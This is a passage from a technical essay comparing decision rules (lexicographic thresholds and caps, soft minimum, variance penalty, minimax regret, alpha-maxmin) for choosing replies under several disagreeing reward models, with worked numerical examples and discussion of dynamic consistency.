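Capping produces no cycles, because each option has a fixed list of capped scores and dictionary order is transitive. The choice between two options also doesn't depend on what else is available. If we cap the top model in the earlier table at 2, y ranks above z and z above x, whether the agent compares them in pairs or all at once. The order of priority matters less too, and Tercan and Prabhu observe that it becomes irrelevant when some option can reach all the required levels. For example, putting B before A would give the same result,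 because Even and Mixed reach both caps.

The caps have to be realistic, however. If the cap on A is above 12, Push alone scores highest under A, and the agent sends it. A cap also needs a fixed zero, which reward models trained on comparisons lack by default, so a score of 8 may be excellent for one question and mediocre for another.

Tercan and Prabhu leave the final objective uncapped because it is meant to be open-ended. In the running example, an agent that searches widely would look for replies that reach 8 under A and 7 under B, then push C's score as high as it can. Capping therefore protects the top model from over-optimisation but not the last one. A developer could put the most trustworthy model last, or cap the last model too. With a cap of 3 on C, Even and Mixed tie, and the agent could pick one at random or take whichever the reference policy (the known behaviour before optimisation)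 would produce more often.

For options with uncertain outcomes, capping the expected score can give a different result from capping the score of each outcome. If an option has a one-in-ten chance of an outcome that A scores at 80 and otherwise scores 0, its expected score is 8, which reaches a cap of 8. If the agent caps each outcome first, the 80 becomes 8 and the expected score is 0.8. Capping each outcome prevents an unlikely, overrated outcome from making up for a likely score of 0. It also satisfies independence, because the agent then applies Hausner's rule to a new set of utility functions.

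### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

An agent that takes many actions in a row can apply a threshold to each action or to its whole policy. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) studies algorithms of both types.

In one family of algorithms, the agent estimates the total future reward of every action under each reward function. At each step it discards the actions that are more than a threshold t below the best under the first reward, then filters the remaining actions the same way under the second, and so on. The paper proves that the agent ends up with a strictly lexicographic optimum if, among other conditions, t is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. It acknowledges that this is a strong condition, since that difference generally can't be known in advance. A threshold that small can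 allow for errors in the agent's estimates, but not for errors in the reward model itself.

For larger thresholds, they prove a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the agent's shortfall under the first reward is at most

t / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With t = 3 and γ = 0.99, the agent can lose up to 300 points of discounted reward. This is stepwise erosion again, now with a limit. The same bound covers the second reward but not the third. The reason is probably that a looser first round lets in actions with higher scores under the second reward, which can then eliminate the actions that the third would favour.

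Applying the threshold to the whole policy avoids this build-up. The other family of algorithms in Skalse and colleagues' paper maximises each objective in turn, keeping every earlier one within t of the level it reached. In their version t shrinks towards zero during training, so this method also approaches strict priority.

They see it as an advantage that the developer needn't know beforehand how much safety the environment allows. An ordinary constraint might be impossible to meet or looser than necessary, whereas a lexicographic agent finds the highest level of safety it can reach. This works well if the safety reward is correct, but if it is a learned proxy, the agent will push it as high as possible before considering anything else.

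Caps avoid this pressure but make learning harder. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. Li and Czarnecki's *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Gábor and colleagues adapted this calculation by cutting off each estimate at its cap. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the Bellman equation doesn't hold for such problems, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

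For example, a courier may have a 30-minute deadline and a lower-priority wish to save fuel. Whether a slower, more fuel-efficient road is acceptable at a junction depends on how many minutes the courier has already used, so an algorithm that uses only the courier's location can't determine this. Tercan and Prabhu show that existing methods can also fail on the common task of reaching a goal as the first priority and taking a good route as the second, and sometimes never reach the goal.

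Their own algorithm adjusts the policy directly. Each update improves the most important objective that hasn't reached its cap, in a direction that preserves the objectives ranked above it. They also describe a slower approach that uses standard methods for constrained problems. The developer imposes the most important requirement, then adds the others in order until no policy can meet them all.

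According to Tercan and Prabhu, Wray and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges when the slacks are small enough, but slacks that small usually can't express what users want. Other researchers found that the algorithm could still be useful with larger slacks, though convergence is then not guaranteed.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps this layered structure for route planning. Its planner first minimises the largest single cost along the route. It then keeps all actions within a small slack of the best and chooses among them by the next objective, which may be a total cost. To do this, the planner includes the largest cost so far in the state. In the courier's case, adding a running count of the minutes used to the state would supply the missing information.

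### Choosing the order and the thresholds

Most of this research assumes several objectives that all matter, such as safety and speed. Ranking safety above speed is then a value judgement. Priority is harder to justify when the reward models are rival guesses about a single true reward. If only one of B and C is correct, ranking B first means choosing the action that scores higher under B whenever the difference is clear, even if C is more likely to be correct or the actions differ far more under C.

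Importance and reliability, the two possible reasons for ranking a model first, can conflict. A model of physical danger may matter most but be the least accurate, because dangerous replies are rare in its training data. A developer could put it first with a wide threshold, so that it decides only clear cases, or cap its score at an acceptable level of safety. The best order may also vary between situations, which *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) addresses.

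A system could also learn the order from people's choices. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated people who followed five choice rules, including a lexicographic semiorder with a threshold of 0.2 on attributes that ranged from 0 to 1. They trained four kinds of machine-learning model to predict the choices, and the more flexible kinds generally did better than those that assumed a fixed formula.

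Predicting choices is easier than recovering all the priorities behind them. With four attributes drawn at random from that range, the top attribute settles 64 per cent of choices, the second 23 per cent, the third 8 per cent and the fourth 3 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent are ties. So only about three in a hundred observed choices would provide any evidence of how the person uses the fourth attribute.

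To set thresholds, a developer can start by training a reward model several times with different random seeds, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, and measuring how much the difference between two replies' scores varies between versions. For models trained on comparisons, the developer can also choose a threshold according to how large a majority should count as a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.4 points corresponds to about 60 per cent of people preferring the higher-scoring reply, so a threshold of 0.4 treats any smaller majority as a tie. Neither method detects an error that all versions of the model share.

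Using a single threshold also assumes that the model is equally accurate for every reply. Manzini and Mariotti mention a more general structure, the *interval order*, in which the threshold can depend on the options the agent is comparing. That would suit reward models, since a threshold measured on ordinary replies will be too small for the unusual ones that a wide search finds. The developer should therefore measure errors on replies the search has selected, and repeat the measurement whenever the search becomes more powerful.

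## Rules between the average and the worst case

In the running example, Mixed has the second-highest mean and the second-highest lowest score, so a moderately cautious agent might reasonably send it. Alpha-maxmin never picks Mixed because it ignores the middle score. The soft minimum and the variance penalty use every model's score and can pick it at some levels of caution set by the developer.

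### The soft minimum

The soft minimum values an option at

V(a) = −β · log Σᵢ pᵢ · exp( −Sᵢ(a) / β )

where log is the natural logarithm and β is a positive number in the same units as the scores. The exponential makes low scores count for more. At β = 2, a score 2 points below another contributes about 2.7 times as much to the sum. With equal probabilities, Push is then worth 2.2, Even 6.8, Mixed 5.1 and Idle 0, so the agent sends Even.

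Hahami and colleagues derive this formula from a game against an adversary. The agent starts with probabilities pᵢ for the models, and the adversary replaces them with probabilities qᵢ that make the option look worse. The adversary pays β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from p:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ · log( qᵢ / pᵢ )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If three models are equally probable, putting all the probability on one of them gives a divergence of log 3, or about 1.1, which costs 2.2 points at β = 2. The option's value is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

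V(a) = min over q of { Σᵢ qᵢ · Sᵢ(a) + β · KL(q‖p) }

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one model to another must not change the total. This requires Sᵢ(a) + β · log(qᵢ/pᵢ) to be the same for every model, which gives

qᵢ = pᵢ · exp( −Sᵢ(a)/β ) / C, with C = Σⱼ pⱼ · exp( −Sⱼ(a)/β )

Substituting this into the total cancels the terms containing scores and leaves −β · log C, which is the soft minimum. For Push at β = 2, the adversary takes almost all of A's probability and leaves B with 38 per cent and C with 62 per cent. Push's mean score falls from 11 to 1.38, and the adversary's penalty adds 0.87, for a total of 2.25.

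When β is very large, the adversary barely changes the probabilities, and the soft minimum is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the model with the lowest score, and the rule becomes maxmin. In the running example, the agent sends Even when β is below about 6.9, Mixed from there to about 22.8, and Push above that.

The soft minimum needs scores with a common zero and a common unit. If we multiply every score by 10, we must also multiply β by 10 to keep the same choices. At β = 2, subtracting 10 from all of A's scores has the same effect on the ranking as making A about 148 times as probable relative to the others, so the agent switches from Even to Mixed.

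### Is the adversary justified?

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the same criterion in 2001 for people who have a best guess at the probabilities but don't fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, identifies the conditions on preferences that lead to it. He starts from a broad family of rules in which an adversary can change the probabilities but incurs a penalty for doing so, and shows that adding Savage's *sure-thing principle* leaves only rules whose penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

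For reward models, this means that a score two options share under one model doesn't affect their ranking, which is the consequence of independence described earlier. The soft minimum meets this condition because each model contributes a separate term to the sum. Maxmin doesn't meet it, since it ranks scores of (30, 2, 1) and (5, 5, 1) equally but prefers the second option if model C's score rises to 10 for both. Strzalecki's theorem concerns uncertainty about facts, with one utility function, so applying it to reward models again assumes a common scale.

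The theorem doesn't show that an agent should imagine an adversary in the first place. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that leads to the opposite attitude. It treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a reply with reward r counts as optimal, after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero, and averages this over the possible rewards. The resulting value is

β · log Σᵢ pᵢ · exp( Sᵢ(a) / β )

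which is never below the mean. At β = 2, it gives Push 27.8 points, and Push wins easily. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify caution. The case for the soft minimum depends on expecting errors to work against the agent, which is reasonable when training keeps searching for replies that the reward models overrate. Hahami and colleagues support their account with theory alone and report no experiments.

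### Separating caution from belief

The soft minimum is a special case of a rule that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, developed for uncertain facts. Applied to reward models, their rule ranks options by

Σᵢ pᵢ · φ( Sᵢ(a) )

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is the averaging rule. If φ curves downwards, each extra point adds less than the one before, so the agent dislikes disagreement between the models. Choosing φ(x) = −exp(−x/β) gives the same ranking as the soft minimum, and maxmin is the limit as aversion to disagreement becomes infinite.

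One advantage of the smooth model is that it separates the agent's beliefs, described by the probabilities, from its caution, described by φ. Under maxmin, a larger set of models could reflect either more uncertainty or more caution. The 2002 working paper on the smooth model describes a manager who gets different estimates of a venture's chances from several experts and has some idea of how credible each expert is. Under maxmin, the manager could use credibility only to decide which experts to leave out, whereas the smooth model lets the manager give more credible experts more weight.

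The exponential form also keeps the ranking the same when every score rises by the same amount. The logarithm lacks this property. If φ is the logarithm and the models are equally probable, the agent ranks options by the geometric mean of their scores. Mixed then narrowly loses to Even, by 6.87 to 6.95. But if we add 20 to every score in the table, Push wins with 28.5, against 27.7 for Mixed and 27.0 for Even. The working paper proves that only straight lines and exponentials always keep the ranking fixed under such a shift. This makes the exponential attractive for reward models, whose zero is often arbitrary.

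Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues infer them from how a person would bet on which probability distribution is correct. They acknowledge that such a bet may be impossible to settle directly, and suggest betting instead on an event that people can check. It is hard to think of such an event for reward models, since observing an outcome doesn't reveal its true reward.

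Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from choices among ordinary acts, without needing these bets. They also study a special case in which the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the correct distribution. But even unlimited data often can't reveal the correct reward.

### The variance penalty

The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

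V(a) = mean(a) − λ · variance(a)

Hahami and colleagues show that this rule equals the soft minimum exactly, with λ = 1/(2β), when the agent's uncertainty about a score is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). For other distributions, the rule keeps only the first two terms of a longer series.

In the running example, with equal probabilities, the variances are 180.7 for Push, 0.67 for Even, 14 for Mixed and 0 for Idle.

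| λ | Push | Even | Mixed | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.97 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 0 | Mixed |
| 0.5 | −79.33 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0 | Even |

(These variances divide by the number of models. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less, as statisticians do when estimating a variance from a sample, and Even and Mixed would then tie at λ = 0.05.)

At λ = 0.5, the rule ranks Idle above Push, although every model scores Push higher. With only those two replies available, the agent would send Idle, the polite refusal. This violates *dominance*, the principle that an option is better if every model scores it higher. The violation starts at a λ of only about 0.061.

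This happens because a high score from one model raises the variance as well as the mean. Once a score is more than 1/(2λ) points above the mean, each further point lowers the option's value. At λ = 0.5, that threshold is 1 point, and A's score for Push is 19 points above the mean.

The variance penalty makes A's high score a reason to avoid Push. One could defend this by arguing that such an extreme score is evidence of an error, but even if the agent ignored A completely, Push would still score 2 and 1 under the other models, and Idle would score 0 under both.

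The same problem arises in finance, where investors have long compared portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) regard this rule as economically meaningless where it violates dominance by ranking a portfolio lower for having higher returns. They replace it with the closest rule that never does so.

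The variance penalty also corresponds to an adversary who changes the probabilities, but this adversary is penalized according to the squared changes and can make the new weights negative. At λ = 0.5, the adversary gives A a weight of −6 for Push, so A's 30 points count as −180. The repaired rule forbids negative weights. For Push, this is equivalent to reducing A's score from 30 to 3 before applying the variance penalty, which makes Push worth 1.67 and puts it back above Idle.

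*Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out a remaining weakness in the repaired rule, which ignores further improvements in a model's score once the adversary has reduced that model's weight to zero. If A's score for Push rose from 30 to 40, the repaired value would stay at 1.67. The soft minimum would rise very slightly, because its adversary never reduces a model's weight to zero.

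#### What the variance leaves out

Suppose eight of ten equally probable models give a reply 10 points and two give it 0. A second reply gets 6 points from eight models and 16 from the other two. Both have a mean of 8 and a variance of 16, so the variance penalty ranks them equally at every λ, even though the outlying scores are low for the first reply and high for the second. At β = 2, the soft minimum is 3.2 for the first reply and 6.4 for the second. The next term in the series would distinguish them because it depends on whether the outliers are high or low.

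Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as a default when the developer has only a few models. A small sample can easily miss the worst models, so the soft minimum calculated from it tends to be too high, and at small β a single low score can dominate the result. Estimating the further terms in the series takes many models. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent with five models, if the scores are Gaussian.

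When extreme scores are common, one suggested rule is to average only the lowest part of the distribution. If the agent averages the lowest 80 per cent, it gives an option's two lowest scores full weight and its highest score 40 per cent weight. Push is then worth 6.25, Even 6.75 and Mixed 7, so Mixed wins. Even wins if the share averaged is below 75 per cent, and Push wins if it is above about 83 per cent.

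The variance also has to measure the right kind of uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common method is to train several reward models and calculate the variance of their scores. Some developers instead train a single model to predict both an average score and a variance, which represents noise in the preference data. People may disagree about a joke even when the model predicts exactly how divided they are. A penalty on this predicted variance would discourage jokes but do little to discourage replies that the model overrates.

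#### Choosing lambda

Earlier researchers found that the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation in language models, but they treated λ as a free parameter. Hahami and colleagues propose deriving λ from a penalty that many developers already use. To discourage a language model's policy from changing too much in training, these developers subtract β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. Using the same β for reward uncertainty gives λ = 1/(2β) without further tuning.

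This makes some sense, because a small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy, where the reward models are likely to be less reliable, and also produces a larger variance penalty. But the two values of β have different roles, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they needn't be equal. A developer with poor reward models may want to be cautious about the models' scores even while keeping the policy close to the reference.

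### Minimax regret

The rules so far penalise a reply for a low score even if no other reply would have scored higher. *Regret* measures what the agent loses by not choosing the best available option. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines it for a decision-maker who doesn't know which utility function is correct. In the notation used here, the regret of option a under model i is

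Rᵢ(a) = max over b of Sᵢ(b) − Sᵢ(a)

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest. The running example gives these regrets:

| Reply | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Even | 22 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Mixed | 18 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Idle | 30 | 9 | 6 | 30 |

The agent sends Push. A has the widest range of scores, so the largest regrets come from not sending the reply A scores highest. On range-normalised scores, the largest regrets are 0.83 for Push, 0.73 for Even, 0.60 for Mixed and 1 for Idle, so the agent sends Mixed, which has the smallest. Every model's best reply scores 1 on that scale, so minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the lowest score.

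Minimax regret needs common units but not common zeros, since a constant added to all of a model's scores cancels out when regret is computed. It can therefore use reward models trained on comparisons without correcting for the constant that varies from prompt to prompt. It is also less prone to paralysis than maxmin. Maxmin rejects the policy from earlier that scores 20, 10 and −1 against a status quo of 0. Minimax regret accepts it, because its largest regret is 1, while the largest regret for keeping the status quo is 20.

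But the choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent doesn't choose. Without Push, the largest regret is 3 for Mixed and 4 for Even, so the agent sends Mixed. If the agent can also send a new reply that scores 0 under A and B but 11 under C, the largest regrets become 8 for Mixed, 5 for Even and 12 for the new reply, so the agent switches to Even.

#### Planning with uncertain rewards

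Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to an agent that takes a series of actions and knows only that each reward lies within certain bounds. They attribute the criterion to Leonard Savage, who suggested it but didn't endorse it. If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ and the true rewards lie within those bounds, no other policy can have an expected score more than δ higher, a guarantee the averaging rule doesn't give.

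The agent can also use regret to decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier's agent asks whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its bounds. It concentrates on rewards that are very uncertain and that affect either its current policy or the alternative policy it would most regret not choosing. In 20 small random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. By then, the bounds still had about 68 per cent of their original total width, because the agent had mostly ignored rewards that didn't affect the decision.

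In a problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, the regret-based agent found a near-optimal policy within 200 questions. Its questions covered 12 per cent of the combinations, compared with 68 per cent for a comparable maxmin agent. After the earliest questions, the regret-based agent also had better worst-case scores than the maxmin agents, because its questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

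These experiments assume that the true reward lies within the initial bounds and that every answer is correct. The candidate rewards also share one scale, since the bounds set numerical limits on a single reward function. Separately trained reward models may not share a scale, and the true reward may lie outside the range they cover.

Minimax regret takes a lot of computation when the set of rewards is continuous. A planner can often solve maxmin one step at a time, but with regret the adversary must choose one reward function and keep it throughout. Regan and Boutilier's method keeps a short list of pairs, each containing a reward function and a rival policy. It repeatedly finds the best policy against that list, then adds the pair that this policy would regret most. The exact version was practical only for small problems, though an approximation kept the average error well below 10 per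 cent. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) tries to reduce the computation by searching more efficiently for the policies that are optimal under at least one possible reward.

Regret is much easier to calculate with only three reward models, because the agent can optimise for each one separately to find its highest score. But for a language model, this means searching for the replies that each reward model scores highest, including any that exploit A's flaws, and measuring every other reply against those inflated scores.

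## Acting over time while learning which model is right

Regan and Boutilier's agent asks questions before it settles on a policy, and many agents can learn about the right reward as they act. They need to decide what to find out and what to do after each answer. A natural requirement is *dynamic consistency*, which means that if a plan looks best now, its later steps should still look best when the time comes to take them. Maxmin can violate this when the agent gets new information, and a lexicographic semiorder can violate it even without new information because its preferences can form cycles.

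The averaging rule is dynamically consistent if the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the assistant can ask the user a question before replying. The user says yes with probability 0.9 if A is correct, and with probability 0.1 if B or C is. A plan that sends reply a after a yes and reply b after a no has a mean score of

P(yes) · Σᵢ P(i | yes) · Sᵢ(a) + P(no) · Σᵢ P(i | no) · Sᵢ(b)

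Each reply appears in only one of the two sums, so the best plan maximises each sum separately. The agent maximises the same sums after hearing the answer, so it has no reason to change the plan. If the three models start out equally probable, a yes raises A's probability to 82 per cent and the agent sends Push. A no lowers it to 5 per cent and the agent sends Even. The plan's mean score is 13.3, compared with 11 for sending Push without asking. A free answer can't lower the mean, because the agent could ignore it.

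Under maxmin, this question has no benefit, because C never scores a reply above 6 and Even already guarantees 6 points. The agent sends Even regardless of the user's answer, which is consistent but wastes the evidence.

### Paying not to know

With other scores, a maxmin agent can prefer to avoid free information. On the forum LessWrong, So8res describes a friend who follows maxmin and knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 40 and 60 per cent. Two bets cost 50 cents each. One pays $1.10 on heads and the other $1.10 on tails. At worst, each has an expected value of 0.4 × 110 − 50 = −6 cents, so the friend rejects either bet alone. He accepts both together because they cost $1 and return $1.10 however the coin lands.

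Now suppose that a second coin, which is fair, decides which of the two bets the agent gets. If the agent has to accept or refuse before this coin lands, accepting has an expected value of

½ · (110p − 50) + ½ · (110(1 − p) − 50) = 5 cents

whatever the first coin's chance of heads, p. The agent therefore accepts. But if it sees the fair coin first, it faces a single bet worth −6 cents at worst, and refuses. It would pay up to 5 cents not to see the fair coin before deciding.

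The example also works for uncertainty about reward. Suppose model X scores one task at 16 and another at −6, and model Y reverses these scores. These are the values of the two bets when p is 0.6 and when it is 0.4. Declining a task scores 0 under both models, and a fair coin decides which task the user brings. Agreeing in advance to do either task has an expected score of 5 under both models, so a maxmin agent agrees. If the agent learns which task it is before deciding, its lowest score for doing the task is −6, so it declines.

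Other rules that penalise disagreement between models have the same problem. With X and Y equally probable, the soft minimum also accepts the task in advance and declines it afterwards if β is below about 10.3, and the variance penalty does the same if λ is above about 0.04. Minimax regret accepts the task both in advance and afterwards, at least with these numbers.

### Is it irrational to refuse information?

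Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that consequences like this undermine the claim that aversion to unknown odds is rational. An earlier version of the paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), uses an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10, so a bet on "red or yellow", which wins two times in three, is worth 6.7. A bet on "black or yellow" might be worth only 3.3, so a maxmin agent chooses "red or yellow".

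Suppose the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance that it is black could now be anything from 1/3 to 1. A bet on black is worth at least 3.3, but a bet on red might be worth nothing, so the agent wants to switch to black.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee to choose after the news, intending to bet on red. It then bets on black instead and ends up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when it could have had "black or yellow" for free. An agent that does foresee the switch avoids the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at data for this reason should be embarrassed. Smokers may sensibly throw away their cigarettes, because they can't reason away a craving, but people can revise the model they use to make decisions.

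Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the agent avoids the news because accepting it means losing the ability to hold itself to the bet on red, not because it is averse to information as such. If the agent could commit to a plan, information could never hurt it, because it could plan to ignore what it learned.

He changes the example so that the news is useful. Without the news, the agent can bet only on red or on "black or yellow". With it, the agent can win on yellow and bet on red otherwise, which raises the guaranteed value from 3.3 to 6.7 if the agent can commit to that plan. If it can't, it switches to black and the guaranteed value returns to 3.3, so it gains nothing from the news.

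Siniscalchi argues that a theory of choice under unknown odds can fully have only two of three properties: the freedom to represent any attitude to unknown odds, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice. He considers each combination coherent, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment a matter of taste.

Siniscalchi's argument is persuasive for people who have thought about their preferences and decided to keep them. But a developer choosing a rule for an agent has no such preferences to respect, so the advice to change the model is more convincing. If the information is feedback about the reward, an agent with a reason to avoid it is a practical problem, even if its preferences are coherent.

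### Choosing the whole policy in advance

One solution is for the agent to commit at the start to a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation. In the example with two tasks, it agrees to do either one and gets an expected score of 5 under both models. It no longer has a reason to avoid hearing which task it is.

The drawback is that the agent must carry out steps it would reject if it decided again at that point. It does a task that one model scores at −6, even though declining would score 0. A developer who adopted maxmin to prevent individual actions like this loses that protection.

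The agent's choices can also depend on events that are no longer possible. In another version of the urn problem, the agent bets on black or red after learning whether the ball is yellow, and can pay 3 beforehand to win on yellow as well. Paying and planning to bet on red guarantees 6.7 − 3 = 3.7, while its best option without paying, betting on black, is worth 3.3. So it pays, and bets on red if the ball isn't yellow. If the price had been 4, it would not have paid, and would have bet on black after the same news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting a sunk cost influence a decision.

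The economists Hanany and Klibanoff get the same behaviour from an updating rule that discards any probability distribution that would make the agent abandon its plan. When the price is 3, the rule discards every distribution that gave red less than a one-in-six chance. The agent that pays and the agent that doesn't therefore end up with different beliefs after the same news.

Planning everything in advance may also be impractical. An averaging agent can wait for an observation and then work out only what to do next, but this agent must compare plans that cover every observation it might make. In a long conversation, the number of possible observations is very large.

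### Rectangular sets

Another solution is to change the set so that the worst cases at each step combine into the worst case overall. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that an agent that follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of distributions is *rectangular* and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. If the news will be either F or G, a rectangular set contains

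m(F) · p(· | F) + m(G) · q(· | G)

whenever it contains m, p and q. Here m gives the chances of the two pieces of news, p gives the probabilities after F, and q gives those after G. A single distribution can then contain both the worst case after F and the worst case after G. The agent can plan backwards from the last step and never wants to change the plan.

Every set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, so a developer can always restore consistency by adding distributions. In the coin example, the added distributions include one in which heads has a 40 per cent chance if the agent gets the bet on heads and a 60 per cent chance if it gets the bet on tails. Accepting in advance is then worth −6 cents in the worst case, so the agent refuses before it sees the fair coin as well as after.

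For reward models, the same construction adds a hybrid that scores the first task as Y does and the second as X does. Taking the minimum over all such hybrids is the same as taking the minimum for each task separately. The per-reply minimum that Eisenstein and colleagues use is therefore a rectangular form of maxmin. An agent that follows it has no reason to avoid information.

The drawback is extra caution. In the example with two tasks, the agent gives up 5 points under both of its original models to protect itself against a hybrid. As with any per-reply minimum, whether this is worthwhile depends on how the models fail.

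In the urn example, the larger set contradicts the agent's knowledge that a third of the balls are black. Combining a distribution with no red balls and one with no yellow balls produces a distribution in which only one ball in nine is black. In the smallest rectangular set, the chance of black runs from one ninth to 1. At worst, "red or yellow" is then worth nothing and "black or yellow" is still worth 3.3, so the agent chooses "black or yellow" and gives up the known two-thirds chance of winning with "red or yellow".

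Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and when. The original set for the urn is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is black, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't exclude the kinds of information that create problems for it.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, responds that consistency should apply to the possibilities the agent itself plans for, which may differ from those in the theorist's example. If the agent thinks it might also learn nothing, its present choice is a plan for both cases and needn't match what it would prefer in one of them. Hill proves that an agent that is consistent in this sense and expects exactly the news in the theorist's example must have a rectangular set, so it wouldn't have the preferences that the critics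 use against it. He also shows that an agent consistent in this sense refuses information only when accepting it would interfere with other information it expected to receive.

A developer often decides what an agent will observe. If the agent also knows what it will observe, Hill's argument is a reason to give it a rectangular set.

### Learning without probabilities for the models

A maxmin agent can learn which reward model is right without assigning probabilities to the models, as an example from Taylor shows. There are two models and three options:

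| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |

Without further evidence, maxmin picks the compromise. Now suppose the agent will see a signal that identifies the correct model with probability 0.75, whichever model that is. If the agent follows the signal, its expected score under each model is

0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75

Maxmin therefore ranks this policy above the compromise. The calculation uses the probability of each signal under each model, but not the probability that either model is correct. Following the signal is better than the compromise whenever the signal is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

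But the agent must commit to the policy before it sees the signal. If it applies maxmin to the three options again after seeing a signal for model 1, the first option's lowest score is still 0, so the agent picks the compromise, as it would have without the signal.

The agent could instead start with a range of probabilities for model 1 and update every probability in it by Bayes' rule. If the range is 40 to 60 per cent, a signal for model 1 moves it to 67 to 82 per cent. The first option is then worth at least 3.33, so the agent follows the signal. If the lower end is 30 per cent, the same signal raises it only to 56 per cent, and the agent picks the compromise. If the range includes zero, no number of signals can raise the lower end, because a probability of zero stays at zero. An agent that decides afresh at each step therefore needs to rule out extreme probabilities in advance.

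Taylor also points out a conflict with her status-quo design, which conditions on O, the information the designers supply. If O already determines the signal, the agent can't learn from the signal. Suppose the signal is an answer someone wrote down yesterday, and O includes the fact that the answer favours model 1. Following the signal then means taking the first option, which scores 5 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, so maxmin picks the compromise.

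The same happens whenever O contains so much that the signal no longer depends on which model is correct. The more detailed O is, the less the agent may be able to learn. Taylor saw no clear way to avoid this without weakening the design's guarantees, which depend on a detailed O.

### Updating under alpha-maxmin

Frick and colleagues show another problem with alpha-maxmin, which is that several combinations of set and alpha can all fit an agent's choices but lead to different choices after the same news.

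One example has three possible states of the world and two agents. The first agent has α = 0.75 and thinks the chance of state 1 is between 1/6 and 5/6. The second has α = 1 and thinks it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Both treat states 2 and 3 as equally likely. The two agents make the same choices, and each assigns a value of 33.3 to a bet that pays 100 in state 1.

Suppose both agents learn that state 3 is impossible, and each updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The first agent's range becomes 2/7 to 10/11, and it values the bet at 44.2. The second agent's range becomes 1/2 to 4/5, and it values the bet at 50. If someone offered a sure 47 instead, the first agent would take it and the second would keep the bet. The agents' earlier choices therefore don't determine how they should respond to the news. Other standard updating rules, such as keeping only the distributions that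 made the news most likely, have similar problems.

Frick and colleagues' second ranking, of undisputed comparisons, solves this by identifying a single set. They then give a condition for updating each distribution in that set by Bayes' rule. Suppose one act is more secure than another and also has more potential, counting only what the acts yield if the news is true. The agent must then like the first act at least as much as the second after learning the news. This condition and the usual ones on the agent's later preferences hold exactly when the agent follows alpha-maxmin with the updated set. Alpha may change when the news arrives, unless a further condition keeps it fixed.

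A developer who directly specifies the set and alpha knows which distributions to update, but the agent may still abandon its plans. Frick and colleagues note that even a rectangular set doesn't generally guarantee dynamic consistency under alpha-maxmin.

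## How far one faulty model can move each rule

A developer who can't tell which reward model is faulty can still work out how much damage one faulty model could do under each rule. The table below shows what each rule chooses with the original scores and how it responds to two errors. In the first, A's score for Push becomes M, and the column shows how high M must be before Push wins. In the second, C falsely scores both Even and Mixed at −5. These results and the worked figures in the rest of the comparison are calculated from invented numbers unless a source is named.

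| Rule | Original choice | Push wins once M passes | Choice if C errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | Push | 21 | Push |
| Minimax regret | Push | 19 | Push |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | Push | 14 | Push |
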